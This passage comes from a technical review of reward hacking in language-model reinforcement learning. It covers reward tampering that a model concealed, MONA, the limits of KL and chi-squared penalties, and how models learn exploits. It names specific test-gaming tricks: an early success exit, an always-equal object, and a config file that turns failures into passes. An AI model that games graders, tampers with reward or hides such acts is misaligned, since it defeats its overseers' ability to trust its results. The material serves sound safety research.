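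Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other ways the agents exploited the physics, drawn from OpenAI's account. Some hiders built on carrying boxes by running away with one endlessly when nothing penalized leaving the play area. Others went from moving ramps out of reach to removing them from the play area by using errors in the contact physics. Seekers that had learned to climb with ramps also learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them upward.

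Agents built each of these sequences on skills they had already learned. Once hiders built forts, getting over a wall earned reward, so seekers learned to use ramps. When hiders then locked the ramps away, surfing became worthwhile, and seekers already knew how to climb. The opposing team's behavior created the intermediate rewards that the designers had left out. Skills probably also carried over between teams, because all agents shared one set of weights. Training with separate weights led to the same six stages but took more episodes.

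Even with this help, surfing took another 270 million episodes after the ramp defense. Scale also mattered, since runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the ramp defense in the episodes allowed. These results from 2019 show that agents can learn long exploits when each stage earns reward. The language models Çağatan and Zhao trained in 2026 didn't have that help.

### From flattery to reward tampering

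Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested a different route to a serious exploit, in which a model first learns milder ones on other tasks. Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The first rewarded agreement with the user's political views, and a later one let the model alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Anthropic then tested the models, without further training, on a final task where they had access to a copy of their own training code and could change their reward.

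The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate of tampering was probably below 0.003%. The series of tasks therefore raised the rate at least about 40-fold, but tampering remained rare.

The model earned reward for cheating on each of the earlier tasks. It had never been rewarded for tampering or any part of it, so the final step was generalization. Partial credit for a five-action exploit would reward some of those actions, whereas the rewards on earlier tasks made a new behavior more likely in a new situation without rewarding any of its steps there.

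If training had continued on the final task, a run of 76,800 rollouts would have sampled tampering about 105 times at the observed rate, even without reinforcement, compared with at most two or three times at the helpful-only model's rate. Generalization can thus aid exploration by supplying the first samples of an exploit, which reward could then amplify, though Anthropic did not test whether it would.

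The setup was also artificial. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden place to plan. Training the model not to be sycophantic substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it, and additional harmlessness training made no significant difference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise interprets the result as generalization to an untrained task and warns that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

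Later work, including *Countdown-Code*, supports the broader idea that cheating carries over, though it does not repeat the 2024 experiment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased rates of cheating by 32% to 170%. Neither study shows a model progressing from mild cheating to tampering with its own reward, so the 2024 experiment remains weak evidence about how often that happens in ordinary training.

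### Removing the incentive with MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent multi-step exploits even if the policy samples them. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and in which at least two steps were jointly necessary but not enough individually. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this connection:

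- ordinary training: maximize r_i + the expected sum of later rewards
- MONA: maximize r_i + a_i

Here r_i is the immediate reward for step i, and a_i is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens next, so an action that secretly prepares an exploit earns nothing from the exploit's success.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

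| Environment | Multi-step exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Write trivial tests | Higher proxy reward, poor code | Lower proxy reward, better code |
| Summarize a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide nationality in the summary | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
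| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push in both | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the programming environment, ordinary training eventually produced ten copies of the same trivial test. For a sorting problem, the tests used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input. Partial versions of this exploit probably earned reward too, because each easier test makes the code a little more likely to pass. Ordinary training was already producing narrower tests after 300 to 400 steps, before the exploit was clearly visible in the training curves.

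The exploit in the loan environment developed in a similar way. The correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality every time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. MONA came close to that, while ordinary training exceeded it by making summaries more negative for one nationality. To see how the exploit developed, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a copy of the original model. Early in training, the copy could use the hidden signal almost as well as the trained model, so changing the summaries was enough to earn the extra reward. Later, the trained model also learned to read the signal better than the copy could, which turned the one-step exploit into a coordinated one.

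The starting model's habits also shaped which exploits it found. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model still hid nationality in the summary's tone, probably because the starting model was reluctant to mention it openly. In early versions of the programming environment, the model hardly ever hacked, and ordinary training led to safe behavior too.

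MONA doesn't depend on such luck. The models sampled multi-step exploits under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the policy unlearned the exploit. Better exploration alone therefore wouldn't make a MONA policy proxy-optimal over the whole episode, because MONA's updates don't optimize for that.

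Ordinary training can fail to reinforce a multi-step strategy even after sampling it. In an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues describe as inconclusive, two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried this and their rewards rose, but they went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the longer episodes and the simultaneous updates to both agents were responsible. The two successful language-model tests are much shorter than real agent tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still lists multi-turn reward hacking as future work.

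MONA's main drawback is that it usually gets less proxy reward than ordinary training, and it can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. If the overseer's approval perfectly reflected future reward, MONA would find the optimal policy, but no real overseer is that accurate. In the camera environment, without approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to solve the task at all, which made it more likely to block the camera. Because of MONA's lower performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

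MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. A model in the programming environment could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Basing approval on real outcomes brings multi-step exploits back. When Farquhar and colleagues scored loan summaries by the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from them, the agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone.

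## What a KL penalty allows and forbids

MONA changes the reward a policy receives for its actions, whereas a KL penalty leaves that reward unchanged and penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference policy. The main reason to use a KL penalty with a learned reward model is that the model's scores are more reliable on responses like those in its training data.

### The penalized optimum

With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

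J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy for this objective has an exact form. For a single prompt, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one. This gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

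π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero however much it would earn.

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a billion rollouts, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β has odds of using the exploit that are exp(1/β) times those of the reference policy.

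| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of rollouts with the exploit at the penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the exploit about 15,000 times more common in the optimal policy. But whether training reaches that policy depends on sampling, and by the sampling formula, ten million rollouts from the reference policy have only about a 1% chance of containing the exploit. A run with β = 0.05 could easily end with a policy that has never used it.

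Such a policy would also score close to the maximum of the penalized objective, J_β. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that J_β equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the penalized optimum. At β = 0.05, that optimum has an expected reward of 0.327 and a penalty of 0.307, so it scores only 0.02 higher on J_β than the reference policy.

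The penalty does little to slow an exploit's early growth. In the equations of *Rate or Fate?*, it pulls the log-odds of a behavior back toward their reference value in proportion to how far they have moved. Adding this pull to the natural-gradient law for an exploit with reward advantage D gives

dθ/dt = D − β(θ − θ_ref)

At the start, θ equals θ_ref, so the KL penalty exerts no pull. Its pull cancels the reward only once the log-odds have risen by D/β, at the penalized optimum. With D = 1 and β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 10, which makes a rare exploit about 22,000 times more common. The plain gradient multiplies both the reward term and the penalty term by p(1 − p), so both are small when the exploit is rare.

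On problems that the reference policy can solve, the penalty gives much better protection. If an honest solution and an exploit both earn 1, the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay the same. If honest solutions appear in 10% of reference rollouts and the exploit in one in a billion, the exploit makes up one in 100 million rewarded responses at any β above zero. If honest solutions earn 0.98 and the exploit 1.00, as in the first example, the exploit becomes more common than honest solutions only when β is below about 0.001. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β = 0, the objective does not depend on the starting model, and its optimum is the ordinary proxy optimum.

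All these results concern the ideal objective. PPO and GRPO optimize only approximations of it, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), so a real run could end at a different policy even with unlimited sampling.

### What a KL budget buys

Developers can also cap the divergence at K nats instead of penalizing each nat. A policy that switches wholly to a behavior with reference probability p diverges from the reference by ln(1/p) nats.

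| Reference probability | Cost of using the behavior every time | Rollouts for a 95% chance of sampling it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 3 billion |

Making an exploit ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence needed to use it in every rollout, but multiplies the number of rollouts needed to find it by ten. For very rare exploits, sampling is therefore a much stronger barrier than the KL penalty. Occasional use requires even less divergence, and one nat is enough to use a one-in-a-billion exploit in about 6% of rollouts.

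Graded scores, such as those from a learned reward model, have a different limit. If the scores have Gaussian-like tails and a standard deviation of σ under the reference policy, K nats can raise their mean by at most σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this from a general inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

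E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[ e^f ]

Let μ be the mean score under the reference policy, and set f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. For Gaussian scores the last term is t²σ²/2, so

gain in mean score ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Two nats of KL divergence therefore allow a gain of at most two standard deviations, and eight nats allow at most four. Aouad and colleagues state the bound for true reward, but the same argument works for a proxy score with the same kind of tails.

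### Gold reward against KL

The best-known measurements of what KL buys in true reward date from 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of people. It compared pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy while tracking the gold score. With d = √KL and a starting score of zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

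- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, because the policy eventually finds responses that the proxy overrates. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves started falling later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

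The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which stays small even for very large n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

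In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but brought no measurable improvement in gold score at that divergence. Its effect on gold score was like that of stopping the run early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In a later experiment in *Correlated Proxies* with a similar pair of reward models, the policy with the best KL penalty ended with a true reward of 16.8, compared with 9.2 without a penalty and 16.4 for the reference policy. The two findings are compatible, because the later one shows that a penalty beats training to the end without one, and an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment might have done just as well.

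Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share s of all responses suits any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

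σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2sM) } )

The K term is the limit proved above. The other term comes from the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2sM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2sM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the data are large.

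The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many raises it by about 2.3 nats. If every response suited every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the data term from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the highest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range of data, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, and the other, called exponential tilting, reweighted sampled responses by the formula for the penalized optimum. For the smallest proxy, trained on error-free labels, they compared how well four functions of M explained the peak gold reward under best-of-n sampling:

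| Peak gold reward grows with | R² of the fit |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

These fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did. The larger proxies supported √(ln M) more clearly when the labels were error-free.

Under the 2026 law, the location of the peak depends on the data, whereas in 2022 it was a constant to fit for each proxy. The 2022 best-of-n curve peaks at a²/(4b²) nats with a gold score of a²/(4b). If a stays fixed and b shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln M), the peak's location grows as ln M and its height as √(ln M), which matches the 2026 law. Neither paper tests this link directly.

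The theory explains why gold reward has a ceiling but not why it declines after the peak. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Gold reward declines only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses.

Their tests also leave out exploration. They selected or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and trained no policy by reinforcement learning. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million had a 0.8% chance of appearing among the responses to any one prompt. The law describes how far to trust a proxy on responses that the reference policy gives fairly often, not how a policy finds rare ones.

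### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit of σ√(2K) fails if extremely high scores are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy can have a true reward no higher than the reference policy's.

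The proof takes the responses that score above some high value t and raises their total probability to c/t. Those responses alone add about c to the average score. As t increases, their total probability falls and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 rollouts raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the reference. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, so no practical KL penalty would prevent it.

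The theorem shows only that these policies exist. In the example, the chance that 5.3 million rollouts from the reference policy would include an error above 10,000 is about one in 190,000. The largest error would typically be around 200. Training could reinforce the response with that error and go on to reach larger errors if similar responses produced them, but the theorem does not cover whether this would happen. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on training dynamics and that, under a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence are both more likely to grow. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value.

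If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, the result reverses, and the penalized optimum's true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, as long as true reward has no upper limit. Two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined in 2024 looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The 2026 data from Aouad and colleagues give similar evidence for gold scores, whose distributions were skewed toward low scores on the four prompts they examined closely. However, these samples can't rule out rare extremes.

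The independence condition is harder to meet. Kwa and colleagues suspect that its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their 2022 experiments even though reward models seem light-tailed, since responses that a proxy overrates may also be worse than average. Rewards limited to 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, so the heavy-tail failure doesn't affect pass-or-fail graders. These graders remain open to ordinary exploits, which require the usual KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats.

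### A simple policy that training did find

A KL penalty can also fail because the reference policy is an imperfect imitation of people. A language model gives some probability to things that the people who wrote its training text would never do, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to those people. If people never take an action and the model takes it in 0.5% of cases, a policy that copies the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people.

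Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap can be large enough to make a KL limit unreliable. Their reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrations, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Each explanation has a variant that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. No past data can distinguish the two. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the variant gets about one billionth of the original's weight, and a policy can make the same switch with a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the imitator. More demonstrations hardly help, because simple events keep occurring for the first time.

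The theorem, like that of Kwa and colleagues, proves only that such policies exist. But Cohen and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, and the policy learned a version of this failure. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified language model, Mixtral, wrote the student's. The agent received a higher reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. The agent's design guaranteed that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole episode stayed within 10 or 20 nats.

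With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so the rest added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

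Silence was probably easy to find because each empty turn increased the reward by itself and made the next one more likely. Policies could therefore learn it in partial steps, unlike many exploits. Even so, one of the four 10-nat runs earned much less reward than the others, and Cohen and colleagues discarded it as insufficiently optimized. In Lyu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, policies also adopted short, fixed patterns, but only after seeding.

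In their 2024 experiment, Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token. If the penalty was weak enough for the agent to learn anything, a high-reward strategy outweighed it once the agent found one. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent. The researchers recommend that developers think about total rather than per-token divergence.

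As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that action has under any plausible explanation of the demonstrations, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. A policy that stayed close to this imitator would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build one in 2024, and the 2025 and 2026 recipes described below use either an ordinary reference model or none.

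### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is lenient with rare behavior because its cost depends on the logarithm of how much more common the behavior has become. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

For a policy that uses an exploit in half its rollouts, the two compare as follows:

| Reference probability of the exploit | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
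|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 249 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 250 million |

*Correlated Proxies* recommends maximizing J(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both measured under the reference policy. The paper proves that any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this objective also has a higher true reward.

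With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.99, λ is about 0.07. Shifting an otherwise unchanged policy toward a rare exploit then incurs a penalty of about 0.07/√p per unit of probability shifted, where p is the exploit's probability under the reference policy. If the exploit's reward advantage is at most 1, the penalty outweighs the reward gain unless the reference policy already uses the exploit in more than about one in 200 rollouts.

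A standard KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. Over a long task, small differences in action can lead to very different situations, as when a controller gives a diabetic patient a little less insulin each time. The paper's penalty instead compares how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

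The 2024 experiments measured true reward under several penalties, each at its best strength:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
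| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. In insulin control it added little, and most of the improvement came from comparing situations. For the chatbot, its lead of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which developers normally don't know. In the gridworld, training directly on the true reward reached only 8.54, less than the best run on a penalized proxy, so the true-reward run stopped short of its optimum.

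*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and uses the same formula for λ. The method still needs an estimate of the correlation r and, for long tasks, a second network to estimate the divergence.

### Whether reasoning models still train with a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets the penalty's strength to zero. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to give the policy more freedom, citing earlier evidence that training stays stable without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) drops it to help the model discover behaviors that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early.

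Some recent work still uses the penalty, though. *iGRPO* (2026) includes one on every token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it in GRPO with a corrected estimate of the divergence, and reports that the best strength varies by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained its specialist models with GRPO settings close to those in earlier DeepSeek work, which suggests that some of them still had a penalty.

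Results are mixed on whether the penalty helps. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a penalty of strength 0.04 delayed the collapse of long GRPO runs but substantially lowered accuracy. It attributes the lower accuracy to reduced exploration. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty in small experiments where reward came only at the end of an episode. The penalty in those experiments measured divergence from the recent policy that had produced the rollouts, so it limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved in total.

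A KL penalty of strength 0.04 can reduce accuracy and still permit a very rare exploit. At that strength, a reward advantage of 1 offsets a divergence of up to 25 nats over a whole response. An exploit that depends on a few unusual tokens can stay within that limit, and the penalized optimum uses the one-in-a-billion exploit in 98.6% of rollouts. A new style of reasoning that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token reaches the same limit in 2,500 tokens. The penalty may therefore penalize long, honest reasoning more than a short exploit. GRPO weakens the penalty further when it divides pass-or-fail rewards by their standard deviation, because this makes the rewards larger relative to the penalty.

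Some versions of GRPO also replace the reference policy with the current one from time to time, which resets the penalty to zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and each stage of training reaches its penalized optimum. The one-in-a-billion exploit rises to 2 in 100,000 rollouts in the first stage, a third in the second, and over 99.9% in the third. The first stage is the hardest to complete, because the policy would still have to find the exploit by sampling at the original one-in-a-billion rate.

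## Exploits found through prior knowledge and reasoning

A rate such as one in a billion applies to one model and one kind of prompt. The rate can be far higher if the model has read about the exploit or the prompt reveals how grading works. The earlier figure of one in ten billion for a five-action exploit assumed blind trial and error. But software documentation explains how to end a test process early or change how a testing tool reports failures, and a model that has learned these steps can write them out together. If the policy attempts the exploit in one rollout in 1,000 and succeeds half the time, the exploit appears once in 2,000 rollouts, before the grader has ever rewarded it.

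Propensity p therefore has two parts:

p = P(plan) · P(success | plan) + P(no plan) · P(success | no plan)

The second part covers exploits that a policy writes by accident, as GPT-OSS-20b appeared to do early on. Knowing how an exploit works raises P(success | plan), but this adds little to propensity if the policy rarely thinks of using it. The exposure that Lyu and colleagues measured includes both parts.

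### Training on examples of exploits

EleutherAI built a test environment called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows which programs succeed only because of the flaw. The easiest exploits require little more than inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to a case with a known answer. Every problem description includes a hint that reads like a specification, a log or an error message, so a model could in principle work out the exploit from the prompt.

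Even with the hints, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI considered such prompts too unlike ordinary training to be useful. It trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, and tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks in that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

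EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Held-out exploits found when told to look | Held-out exploits used when not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them unprompted at least five times as often. If those rates carried over to reinforcement learning, a group of eight rollouts would include at least one exploit about 90% of the time for GPT-OSS and at most 34% of the time for Qwen. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen's low rate of unprompted exploits explained its slow learning in the earlier runs, but had not yet run reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS to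 compare.

*Countdown-Code* compares training with and without cheating solutions in the fine-tuning data. The data contained about 187 of them because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the tests. When they removed the cheating solutions and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout instead of reaching 96%. The model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than in any other condition.

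Even the models that later cheated did so in almost no rollouts at the start of reinforcement learning, so a quick check then could easily have missed the effect of the examples.

The share of cheating examples mattered as well as their number. In further runs, the researchers fine-tuned models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating solutions. Larger shares led to earlier cheating. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate, which had stayed below 20% after the original 1.2% mixture, reached about 80% with all three new mixtures. The 5% mixture contained 100 cheating solutions, fewer than the original data, so the model's earlier low rate was due to the low share of cheating examples rather than a low number of them.

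### Descriptions in documents and prompts

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested descriptions, which explain that an exploit exists but, unlike examples, don't show a model using it. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they adapted an earlier Anthropic experiment to open models, using hard programming problems with three loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that makes the testing tool report failures as passes.

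In some runs, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, papers and blog posts about the loopholes, and didn't mention the loopholes in the later prompts.

| Stage and source of knowledge | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, nothing added | Never hacked | Never hacked |
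| Before reinforcement learning, documents | Hacked very rarely | Hacked very rarely |
| After reinforcement learning, documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| After reinforcement learning, prompt | Learned to hack at most KL penalties | Learned to hack at most KL penalties |
| After reinforcement learning, documents and prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

When asked general questions about reward hacking, models that had trained on the documents mentioned the specific loopholes 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that hadn't. But they almost never used a loophole without encouragement. To get Olmo to learn hacking from the documents alone, Golechha and colleagues had to increase the group size and loosen the limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability, both of which help a rare behavior spread.

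The comparison without added knowledge is weaker than the one in *Countdown-Code*. The original models never hacked before reinforcement learning, but the baseline runs that included reinforcement learning had the loopholes closed, so they don't show whether the original models would have learned to hack.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested four other open models with the same three loopholes. All four learned to hack within 500 training steps, whether the loopholes were described in the prompt or in earlier documents. Forbidding the hacks in the prompt delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. The models settled on different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file.

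Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents discussing reward hacking without demonstrating it can increase or decrease the behavior.

A model's resistance to hacking in one environment is poor evidence of its resistance in another, so these results do not support a simple ranking of model families. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated in *Countdown-Code*, even after fine-tuning on cheating examples, but readily learned to hack from documents about the testing tool. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in *Countdown-Code* without any examples but was the slowest of the four models to hack after the documents. GPT-OSS used new exploits far more readily than Qwen after EleutherAI's examples, yet failed to learn from the Institute's documents.

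Knowledge of exploits can also make models more likely to use them, without any training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues showed other models programs that their hacking Qwen agent had written for different tasks, then asked those models to write their own. After seeing three programs, Gemini-3.1-Pro used one of the exploits in 69% of its submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 52%, and in 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Programs from a version of the agent trained by reinforcement learning without the documents led to almost no hacking, probably because they contained few hacks to copy.

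### Predicting what the grader accepts

A model doesn't need to know an exploit in full beforehand if it can work out what the grader checks. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that seemed to reason about the grader or the reward in almost every test environment.

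Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured when this ability develops. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with the same three loopholes but told it nothing about them or about the tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs, including known hacks, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might exploit the grader. Two other language models scored the answers.

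| Ability or behavior | Training step at which it passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | 103 |
| Hacking in at least 25% of rollouts, twice in a row | 164 |

The answers helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts, those that did best on all three questions hacked in 37% of rollouts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did worst.

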